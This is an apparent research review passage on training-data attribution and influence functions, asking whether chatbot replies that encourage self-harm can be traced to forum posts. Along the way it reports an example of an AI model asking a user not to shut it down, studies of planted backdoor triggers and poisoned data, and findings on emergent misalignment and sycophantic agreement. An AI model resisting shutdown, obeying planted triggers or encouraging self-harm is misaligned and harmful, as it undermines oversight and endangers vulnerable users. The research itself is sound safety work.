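OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Code is very different from forum posts, but paraphrasing also breaks up matches. A chatbot that expressed a forum's attitudes in its own polite style might share no long phrase with any post.

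The tool prioritizes rare words, which is a particular problem for tracing self-harm encouragement. Praise and reassurance consist mostly of common words, so the tool may highlight a span with a medical term or a person's name instead of a warm sentence of approval. It also cannot match an argument that a post develops over a whole paragraph, because spans stop at the end of a sentence.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) offers some evidence about which parts of a reply tend to match training text. The researchers applied OLMoTrace's method to moral judgements that OLMo-2-32B made in several languages, and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% were in its explanation and about 1% were in the decision itself.

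The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. But the approval in a harmful reply may be just as short. A few ordinary words can turn a neutral discussion of self-harm into encouragement, and those words may have no distinctive match even when the surrounding text matches many documents.

*InfiniSearch* accepts related keywords and approximate matches as well as identical wording, which could help researchers find a forum post that a reply paraphrases. However, it still measures resemblance, and studies of influence scores have found that the passages that most influence a model to state a fact are often not the ones that state it.

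## Influence scores across a full pretraining corpus

Text matching measures how closely a training document resembles a reply, whereas influence scores estimate how the reply's probability would change if that document counted slightly more or less in training. Researchers can compute these scores without training a second model. The underlying formula comes from 1970s statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters but searched only part of the models' training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) scored every document in a pretraining corpus.

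### The influence function

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. The loss on a document is low when the model gives that document's text a high probability. Let θ stand for all the parameters, L(m, θ) for the loss on document m, and J(θ) for the average loss over the N documents in the corpus.

Suppose training has reached the lowest point of J. The gradient of J, which lists its slope in the direction of each parameter, is then zero:

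∇J(θ) = 0

Now add an extra copy of document m with a small weight ε. The lowest point moves to wherever

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(m, θ) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

H is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, of J. Each entry gives the rate at which one of J's slopes changes as one parameter changes. If J curves steeply in some direction, the rest of the corpus strongly constrains the parameters along it, so one more document hardly moves them that way.

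The last ingredient is the reply. Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this reply to the user's prompt. Its gradient shows how the log-probability responds to each parameter. Multiplying that response by the movement of the parameters gives the influence function:

I(m) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

An extra copy of the document has weight 1/N, so adding it changes the log-probability by about I(m)/N. Removing the document changes it by about −I(m)/N. Both estimates are linear approximations, which become less reliable as the change in the data grows.

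### An example with two parameters

Take an invented model with two parameters, trained on 1,000 documents, that tells a user to let pancake batter rest. Suppose that ∇f = (1, 1), so a small increase in either parameter makes the tip more likely. A cookbook page has the loss gradient (−4, 0) and a forum post has (0, −1). The minus signs mean that training on these documents pushes the parameters up. Let H have 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 1/8 and 1. Then

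I(cookbook page) = −[1 × 1/8 × (−4) + 1 × 1 × 0] = 0.5

I(forum post) = −[1 × 1/8 × 0 + 1 × 1 × (−1)] = 1

Removing the forum post would lower the tip's log-probability by about 0.001, making it about 0.1% less likely. Removing the cookbook page would have half that effect. The page's gradient is four times as large as the post's, but it acts on a parameter that the corpus constrains eight times as strongly. Without H, the page would score 4 and the post 1, so the page would wrongly rank higher.

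The scores also depend on the off-diagonal entries of H, which are zero here. If both were 2, the forum post would score 1.5 and the cookbook page −1. An increase in the first parameter would then bring a larger decrease in the second, so the cookbook page would make the tip less likely. Practical methods ignore most off-diagonal entries, which can reverse the sign of a score, as this example shows.

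### Why the exact score is out of reach

A model with 8 billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 64 billion billion entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 128 million terabytes, and inverting the matrix would be even harder.

The derivation also assumes that training ends at a single lowest point of the loss. In practice, developers stop before reaching one, and many settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and add a small constant to its diagonal. The inverse then always exists, but the score now estimates how the model would adapt to an extra document while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. They warn that this can miss larger reorganisations during training.

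Even this matrix is far too large, so they approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). The method first treats the layers as independent, setting every entry that links two layers to zero. Within each layer, it replaces the matrix with a product of two much smaller ones, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

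A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. Its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC then finds the main directions of variation in these matrices, measures how much the gradients vary along each of the million combined directions, and stores those measurements. Computing the inverse then takes little more than dividing by the stored values.

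### The first scores for large models

Even with EK-FAC, scoring a whole corpus requires computing a gradient for every document, which takes as much compute as pretraining the model again. Grosse and colleagues therefore limited the search. For some queries, they used a keyword filter to select 10,000 passages. For others, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages and used the same gradient computations for many queries.

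In one example, an AI assistant asks a user not to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared the reply's theme, and the highest-ranked one came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave.

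Influence was also spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no single passage would have raised a reply's log-probability by as much as 1, and few would have raised it by even 0.1. They concluded that the model had learned these replies from many documents together. If models learn to encourage self-harm in a similar way, a search for the one post behind a reply will usually fail.

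"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" did not test the scores against retraining, which would have taken too much compute. It compared them with a slower, direct calculation of how the model would change if a training example were given more weight while the model was kept close to its original weights and predictions. On this test, EK-FAC did about as well as an older method that takes far longer. The scores also came from pretrained models, although a post-trained assistant wrote many of the replies. They can suggest why the base model could produce such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it.

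### How TrackStar scores a whole corpus

Chang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4. Their copy of the corpus held 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and each model trained on it twice. Their method, TrackStar, computes the gradient of every passage once and stores a compressed version, which researchers can then compare with any number of replies. It has five steps:

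1. **Gradient.** TrackStar computes the gradient of the loss on a passage for all parameters except those that represent individual tokens. For a reply, it counts only the tokens of the reply and not those of the prompt.
2. **Rescaling.** It divides each entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software has already recorded. This stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the score.
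3. **Compression.** It multiplies the result by random matrices that reduce billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the similarity between gradients.
4. **Curvature correction.** It estimates which patterns are common across all gradients and reduces their weight. The estimate mixes training passages with test questions, so it also discounts patterns that come from the wording of the question template.
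5. **Normalisation.** It scales every gradient to length 1, so that long passages with large gradients don't appear at the top of every list.

In symbols, the stored vector for a text z is

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z, θ) / √V]

where V holds the typical squared gradient sizes, P is the random compression and R is the estimate of common patterns. The score for passage m and reply q is

score(m, q) = G(m) · G(q) / (‖G(m)‖ ‖G(q)‖)

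The compression in step 3 is equivalent to LoGra's, another method from 2024. LoGra applies one small random matrix to the input side of each layer and another to the output side. For example, a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million parameters. Reducing each dimension by a factor of eight leaves 96 × 384 = 36,864 numbers.

Normalisation keeps TrackStar scores between −1 and 1. The scores can rank passages, but they do not measure how much less likely a reply would become without those passages. The stored vectors for C4 take up 87 terabytes. Longer vectors were still improving accuracy for the largest model when Chang and colleagues ran out of memory.

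### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence it

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. For each fact, they retrieved the ten highest-scoring passages. One of their two measures was whether these passages stated the fact, as judged by another language model. In a hand check of 200 of the model's judgements, 13% of the passages it accepted did not state the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did.

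The second measure, which they call the tail-patch score, tests influence. They trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this for each of the ten passages and averaged the changes.

They compared TrackStar with BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace also uses, and with Gecko, a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. In the table, the reciprocal rank is 1 if the top-ranked passage states the fact, 1/2 if the highest-ranked passage that states it is in second place, and so on.

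| Method, searching all of C4 | Average reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar without steps 4 and 5 | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar without step 4 | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar chose had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. A second test used Wikipedia sentences that the dataset's creators had already matched to facts. The matching sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52% on average, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

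Many of TrackStar's passages mention only one of the two things a fact connects. Such passages can make an answer more likely in general, as when many pages about Detroit make "Detroit" a likely answer to any question about an American city. Others support an inference. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. A few are noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games, which was the top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

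The tail-patch score inherently favors gradient methods. One step of training moves the parameters roughly along the passage's gradient, so a passage whose gradient resembles the reply's should make the reply more likely. This doesn't guarantee a high score, since the version without steps 4 and 5 also compares gradients and scored close to zero. The test only measures how training on a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how the passage changed the model during pretraining. Chang and colleagues suspect that a fact the model learned early leaves only weak gradients at the end, so the passages it was learned from can receive low scores. The same could happen to forum posts if the model learned their attitudes early in training.

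Keyword search's lead also depends on the test. In *DATE-LM*, a data attribution benchmark, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, which made shared words much less helpful. With the model Pythia-1B, BM25 found 31% of the relevant texts in its top 50 results, while LESS, which compares gradients, found 50%. Tracing encouragement of self-harm is probably closer to this test than to the original one, because such encouragement has no fixed answer whose words a search could look for.

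### Comparing scores with retrained models

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and record how probable a given reply is under each retrained model. They also predict each result by adding up the scores of the documents in the subset:

prediction(S) = sum of score(m) over all documents m in S

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, averaged over many replies. The correlation is 1 if the scores put the retrained models in the right order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. With four retrained models, swapping the middle two in the predicted order would give 0.8.

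Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compared several methods this way on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The training data was Wikipedia text divided into about 233,000 examples. Their own method, LoRIF, compresses each stored gradient further and can therefore keep more detail.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
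| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Gradients without curvature | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

Even the best of these correlations is modest. The methods fast enough to search a stored corpus were less accurate than EK-FAC, and stronger compression reduced their accuracy further. When LoGra and TrackStar used a sixteenth of the storage, their correlations fell to about 0.14 and 0.13. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues removed single examples from a set of 1,024 and averaged the effects over 50 pairs of training runs. LoRIF's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40, and LoGra's was 0.36.

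Another approach avoids the inverse curvature matrix altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, make many small random changes to a trained model's parameters, while keeping them close to their original values. They record the loss on each training document and on the reply after each change. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document supports the reply. The score is the negative of their covariance:

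BIF(m, q) = −Cov[L(m, θ), L(q, θ)]

On a small image classifier, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling suitable changes in language models.

Kreer and colleagues also repeated the whole image experiment five times with different random seeds. The methods broadly agreed within each run, but the LDS varied substantially between runs. They suggest that the LDS may be an unreliable measure, or that influence functions may not capture the true effect of individual training examples. Given these possibilities, a single LDS figure is not proof of accuracy.

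In their conference slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list limits of about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters. The token limit is about 0.03% of the number of tokens in the corpus that TrackStar scored.

### Errors that build up during training

Influence functions use only the finished model. Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't need to assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods against an exact form of retraining. They left one example out of a single training step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged and measured the change in final loss.

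Existing formulas assume that each step moves the parameters directly along the gradient. Most language model developers use AdamW, an algorithm that also takes earlier gradients into account and rescales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the existing kind by continuing the pretraining of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move in each step. The new formula raised the rank correlation with the replayed runs from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest rate they tried, and from 0.48 to 0.84 at a tenth of that rate.

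The results were weaker for Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on example answers. Even with the AdamW formula, the correlation was 0.28 at the highest learning rate and 0.67 at the lowest. In tests on small image classifiers, the formula also ranked examples less accurately when more training followed the step in question, because each later step adds a small error to the estimate.

Pretraining is the hardest case for such a method because it has far more steps and usually a higher learning rate. If a model was trained on a forum's posts in the first tenth of pretraining, the method would have to track their estimated effect through the remaining nine tenths and all of post-training. Investigators would also need a record of which documents were used at each step. Deng and colleagues ran much shorter experiments, so the method would probably be less accurate for pretraining than their correlations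 suggest.

### Recovering text that researchers removed

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence scores against text they had first shown to matter. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with one kind of sentence removed. They then used only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and looked for the removed sentences among the ten with the highest influence scores. The largest corpus contained 5.6 billion tokens, and they scored a sample of 5 million sentences from it.

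For a simple grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For pronouns like "himself", at most 30% did, while keyword search reached 100%. Most of the other influential sentences were still related to the grammar, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both halves of the fact in one corpus, and at most 26% in another, made from Wikipedia. Of roughly 660 facts that the full Wikipedia model had learned, a second model trained without the supporting sentences failed on only 261. For the rest, it could still pick the right answer from a list of candidates, even though no sentence in its training data named both halves.

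Sindlinger and colleagues scored each sentence's influence on the correct and incorrect versions of a test item, then ranked the sentences by the difference. This was necessary for two of the four grammatical patterns, because scores for the correct version alone did not find the right sentences. To trace self-harm encouragement, researchers could score each page's influence on a reply that encourages self-harm and on a supportive reply to the same message. Subtracting the second score from the first should remove much of the influence of pages that are only about the same topic.

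### Toxic examples and safe refusals

DATE-LM includes the test closest to tracing harmful chatbot replies. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples with 10,000 ordinary conversations and trained models on the mixture. They then used each attribution method to rank the training data against other unsafe examples. A good method would rank the hidden unsafe examples first. The unsafe examples came from collections of toxic conversations, harmful requests and attempts to bypass safety training.

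In a harder version, the ordinary data also contained safe refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above all the rest and about 0.01 when the order is random.

| Method | Model | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
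| LESS | Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC | Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | – | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | – | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Every attribution method did much worse once the data included refusals, because the refusals resemble the unsafe examples in style and subject. The performance of the safety classifiers, which label each example by its content, hardly changed. However, identifying harmful text with a classifier does not show that a model's behaviour depended on that text.

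A low result here does not prove that the influence scores were wrong. A refusal repeats the harmful request, so training on it may have affected the unsafe replies, but the test counts it as a mistake regardless. Jiao and colleagues also report that a model became safer after they removed the 30 examples LESS ranked highest and trained again.

The same problem is worse for self-harm forums, because supportive and harmful communities are so alike in subject and tone. If attribution methods fail to distinguish refusals from unsafe answers, they could easily attribute a harmful reply to a supportive forum such as SuicideWatch. DATE-LM did not test this, and its conversations were post-training data, not web pages.

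### Harmful replies at full scale

TrackStar is the only method described above that scored every passage in a corpus of more than 100 billion tokens, but Chang and colleagues measured its accuracy only on facts. They also published examples of influential passages for arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and open-ended writing. None of the full-corpus tests included harmful conversational replies, and the models had not been post-trained.

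No one compared the full-corpus scores with full retraining. Chang and colleagues thought retraining would take too much compute, so they used the tail-patch score. Kreer and colleagues trained 100 models in each run of their image experiment. Doing the same for the 8-billion-parameter model would mean training it 100 times on up to 320 billion tokens each time. Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model, but they scored 3.8 million post-training examples and left validation at pretraining scale to future work.

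A first test on self-harm would take much less computation. Henderson and colleagues reported that C4 contains text from a website that encourages suicide, so the vectors that Chang and colleagues stored may already include some of its pages. Researchers with access to these vectors could write one reply that encourages self-harm and one supportive reply to the same message, compute a gradient for each, and see where the website's pages rank among the 365 million passages. Pages that rank high would be worth removing in a retraining test. The ranks would not show how much the website contributed as a whole, because TrackStar scores are not in units of probability and adding them up for a group of pages does not estimate the pages' joint effect.

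## Removing the documents that influence scores blame

If influence scores correctly identify the documents a behaviour depends on, a model trained without those documents should show less of that behaviour. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran this test for toxicity in *IF-GUIDE*. Toxicity scores do not measure self-harm encouragement, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

### Deleting the highest-scoring documents

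The team trained Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters, on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, cut into passages of 2,048 tokens. The model's own output was toxic too rarely and with too little variety to supply the examples they needed to trace, so they used prompts and continuations that Gehman and colleagues had published. They kept the pairs whose continuation the classifier Detoxify marked as toxic. They averaged the gradients of these examples and used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training passage made toxic continuations more likely.

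They then deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of passages and trained a model from scratch each time. To measure toxicity, they gave each model prompts they had not used to compute the influence scores, generated 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the highest Detoxify score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also counted the prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

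Deleting up to 10% of the passages reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

Some of that damage may come from training on half as much text. Coalson and colleagues do not report what happens when they delete the same number of passages at random, so it is also unclear how much of the 33% is due to the scores. The smaller reductions could partly be noise from the randomness of training. Researchers who compute the linear datamodeling score often train five models per subset to average out this noise. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) reached the same accuracy with two to five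 times fewer training runs by estimating the noise and correcting for it.

When Coalson and colleagues used clean text to replace the passages that Detoxify marked as toxic, the average maximum toxicity of the same model fell 39%, from 0.56 to 0.34. This comparison favours Detoxify, because it also graded the results. It still shows that removing particular text from the corpus could make the model considerably less toxic, and that the influence scores did not identify most of that text.

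### Why the scores picked the wrong passages

Coalson and colleagues give two reasons. First, a toxic sentence is mostly ordinary words and punctuation, so any passage that helps the model predict words like "the" also makes toxic sentences more likely. Such passages can get high scores without containing anything toxic. Second, a long passage may contain only a few toxic words, and a single score for the whole passage can hide them.

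In an invented example, two passages have 2,000 tokens each. The first has 20 insulting tokens that score 5 each and 1,980 other tokens that score −0.04 each, for a total of about 21. The second is an ordinary news article in which every token scores 0.02, for a total of 40. The article ranks higher, even though deleting it would remove no insults.

Subtracting a second set of scores, computed for harmless continuations, fixes the first problem. The scores of ordinary tokens in both passages cancel out if they are the same for harmless continuations as for toxic ones. The article's total then falls to 0, and the insulting passage's total rises to about 100 if its insults have no effect on harmless text. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar subtraction to trace grammatical patterns.

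Subtraction alone would still lead researchers to delete 1,980 harmless tokens along with 20 insulting ones. Coalson and colleagues therefore score each token separately. This is possible because the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient is a sum as well. With the notation used earlier for influence functions, the score of token t is

s(t) = −(g_toxic − g_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t, θ)

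where g_toxic and g_harmless are the average gradients of the log-probability for the toxic and the harmless continuations.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers separate evidence that whole documents are too coarse a unit. It used a classifier to choose medical text to remove from pretraining. For the largest models, removing individual tokens slowed the learning of medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would, while removing whole documents slowed it only as much as a cut of about 30-fold. A harmful attitude may not be contained in individual tokens the way medical knowledge is.

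### The repaired method and its results

Even with these changes, taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work well. The final method, IF-Guide, first marks the top 1% of tokens. It then ranks passages by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score, so passages with only a few marked tokens rank lower. It works down this ranking, selecting each marked token and one neighbour on each side, until it has selected 2% of the corpus.

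The method then changes the training itself. IF-Guide keeps the usual loss for ordinary tokens and reverses its sign for the selected ones:

loss = −Σ log p(t) over ordinary tokens + λ Σ log p(t) over selected tokens

The team set λ = 1, so the loss rises whenever the model gives a selected token a higher probability. Training therefore makes the model less likely to produce these tokens and more likely to produce the others. The table shows the average maximum toxicity for models trained from scratch.

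| Model | Ordinary training | Classifier filtering | IF-Guide | Rise in perplexity with IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 4% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 5% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 29% |

IF-Guide cut toxicity to between a quarter and slightly under a fifth of its original level in models with up to one billion parameters. It harmed performance on ordinary text much more in the two largest models, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the small training set. When they instead used the method to further train finished models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, toxicity fell by a factor of 3 to 4.9 and perplexity hardly changed.

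They also graded the output with a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in otherwise polite text. For Pythia-1B, the average maximum score fell from 0.548 to 0.245. The method evidently affects more than swearing, although stereotyping is still very different from encouraging someone to hurt themselves.

Scores from a small model worked almost as well as scores from the model being trained, and they take less time to compute. Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one H100 graphics processor with Pythia-160M and the team's shortcuts, compared with 145 hours with Llama-3.2-1B and no shortcuts. At the faster rate, scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 44,000 processor-hours. A large laboratory could manage that, but Coalson and colleagues did not test whether scores from such a small model would work for a model hundreds of times larger.

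### Penalising a token and deleting it

IF-Guide's results do not show that the selected tokens caused the toxicity, because the method penalises those tokens instead of deleting them. Deleting a token removes whatever a model would have learned from it, whereas a penalty teaches the model something new. If a thousand websites use the same insult and researchers penalise it on twenty of them, the model may learn to avoid the insult everywhere. Deleting it from those twenty sites would make almost no difference. Coalson and colleagues chose a penalty partly because a model can still learn toxicity from text that they failed to select.

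Their analysis of the models' internal activity also suggests that the penalty did more than removing the selected tokens would have. They averaged Pythia-1B's internal activity on toxic prompts and on harmless prompts, and took the difference as a "toxicity direction". In the ordinary model, adding more of this direction made the output more toxic. In the IF-Guide model, adding it had no effect, but subtracting it raised the measured toxicity to the maximum. They conclude that the direction in this model actively suppresses toxicity. A model that had never seen the selected tokens would not have been trained to do this.

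Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, show that rewriting influential training examples can change a model far more than deleting them. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B and used influence scores to select the 2.5% of training examples that most supported refusing harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety benchmark, where higher is safer, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the selected examples lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Keeping the selected requests but replacing the responses with ones that complied lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for the same replacement in random examples. Rewriting the selected examples was therefore an effective way to change the model's safety, although its safety hardly depended on their original content. The main experiments, on whether four models admit that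 a question has no known answer, gave a similar result.

One IF-Guide result, however, comes much closer to deletion. Coalson and colleagues also trained Pythia-410M with λ = 0, so the selected tokens still served as context for later words, but the model was never trained to predict them. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 for classifier filtering. Adding the penalty lowered it to 0.14, so about three fifths of the total reduction came from not training the model to predict those tokens.

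This is the best evidence in the paper that the toxicity depended on the selected text. It would be stronger with a comparison in which the model ignored an equal number of random tokens, or of swear words from a list. A model that never learns to produce certain insults will produce fewer of them, and a toxicity classifier will give its replies lower scores. But ignoring words of praise and sympathy on a few thousand forum pages might change very little, because a model learns them from almost any text.

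The method is also sensitive to its settings. Average maximum toxicity in Pythia-410M was 0.44 without the neighbouring tokens and 0.48 with two neighbours on each side. Penalties stronger than λ = 1 made training unstable, and the models repeated tokens endlessly. Researchers would need to find suitable settings again for a different harm.

### Finding planted examples

A second group of studies adds harmful examples to the training data so that researchers know which ones an attribution method should find. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test representation-gradient tracing (RepT). RepT works with the model's internal activity at one layer, which takes far fewer numbers to describe than the parameter gradients that influence functions use.

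For each training example and each harmful reply, RepT records the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. It also records the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity at the first token of the response, which shows how that activity would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two into one vector and ranks training examples by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the reply's. The score does not use a curvature matrix or predict the effect of deleting an example.

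All three scored tests used planted data and involved fine-tuning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of each method's 100 highest-ranked examples that were planted, across the models and, for false facts, across two versions of the test.

| Behaviour | Planted examples | RepT | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 250 of 5,000 | 98–100% | 43–56% |
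| Insulting the user after a trigger word | 250 of 5,000 | 100% | 5–10% |
| Repeating a false fact | 100 of 1,000 | 88–98% | 34–53% |

The planted examples as a group clearly caused the behaviours. For instance, Llama 2 7B complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after training on ordinary examples alone, and with 100% after training on a mixture of ordinary and planted examples. But the team did not remove the examples that RepT ranked highest and retrain the model. Judging by its scores, RepT can recognise planted examples, but this may be easy when they all share a theme or a trigger word and the rest are ordinary instructions. In the test by Jiao and colleagues, a simpler method based on internal activity also scored almost perfectly until the data included safe refusals.

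RepT can also score individual tokens. The evidence is one illustrated case from the false-facts test, in which a model had learned to give the symbol for silver as "Na" and RepT highlighted "Na" in the planted examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* states that the method has not been tested on pretraining corpora or on behaviours that arise from many documents together.

Three of the same researchers later ran the missing kind of check with other attribution methods. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some altered so that a trigger in a certain context led to a wrong answer. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. They then ranked the examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities during training, deleted the top 10% and retrained the model. After that, the trigger worked about 5% of the time, and accuracy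 on ordinary questions hardly changed.

This success depended on what they traced. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.872 when they used the score for the wrong answer itself, but 0.481 when they used the average loss over the whole response, because the explanation around the answer diluted the signal. Ordinary words caused a similar problem for Coalson and colleagues. A reply that encourages self-harm has no single answer token to trace, so researchers would have to decide which part of it contains the encouragement.

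### Whether a single forum would be easier

Toxicity is a difficult case because people insult one another all over the web. But a pro-ana forum's posts share a subject and a web address, so investigators could delete them without ranking them. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested a source at least as distinct. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the model gave harmful replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then deleted 6,000 examples, chosen in different ways, and trained again.

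| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky examples deleted | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Another language model's judgement | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

Deleting the whole source eliminated the behaviour. Removing the documents flagged by influence scores, which included 71% of the source, did little better than chance. The gap between 12.2% and 13.9% could be sampling noise, since each figure comes from 800 replies. Concentrating the harmful text in one source therefore did not make influence scores effective, but it made them unnecessary for anyone who already knew the source.

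The risky advice made up half of the training examples, and nothing else in the mixture taught the same behaviour. Neither is likely to be true of a forum in a pretraining corpus. Even if the forum's text is concentrated in one place, the model can learn the behaviour from text throughout the corpus.

Rosser and Lee also studied behaviours they had not planted, in a version of Olmo 3 7B fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples. One was telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording of this kind, yet deleting the highest-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less, whichever method was used to rank them. Deletion also failed to reduce most of the seven behaviours, including presenting both sides of an issue. Many also appeared after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part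 of an assistant's character, which almost any fine-tuning could bring out. When they started from an earlier version of the model, deletion worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings.

Deleting the highest-ranked examples reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Goodfire traced another behaviour, complying with certain harmful requests, in OLMo 2's post-training data. This behaviour had also arisen without planted examples, and removing the flagged data significantly reduced it. Deletion can therefore work without planted examples, but both results concern post-training data.

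These experiments suggest that deleting a forum would most clearly affect what the model could learn almost nowhere else, such as the community's private slang or unusual beliefs. A warm tone and a readiness to agree with the user have many other sources. If a chatbot encourages self-harm mainly because it agrees with whatever a distressed person tells it, deleting the forum would probably change its replies very little.

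## Estimating the effect of a whole subcorpus

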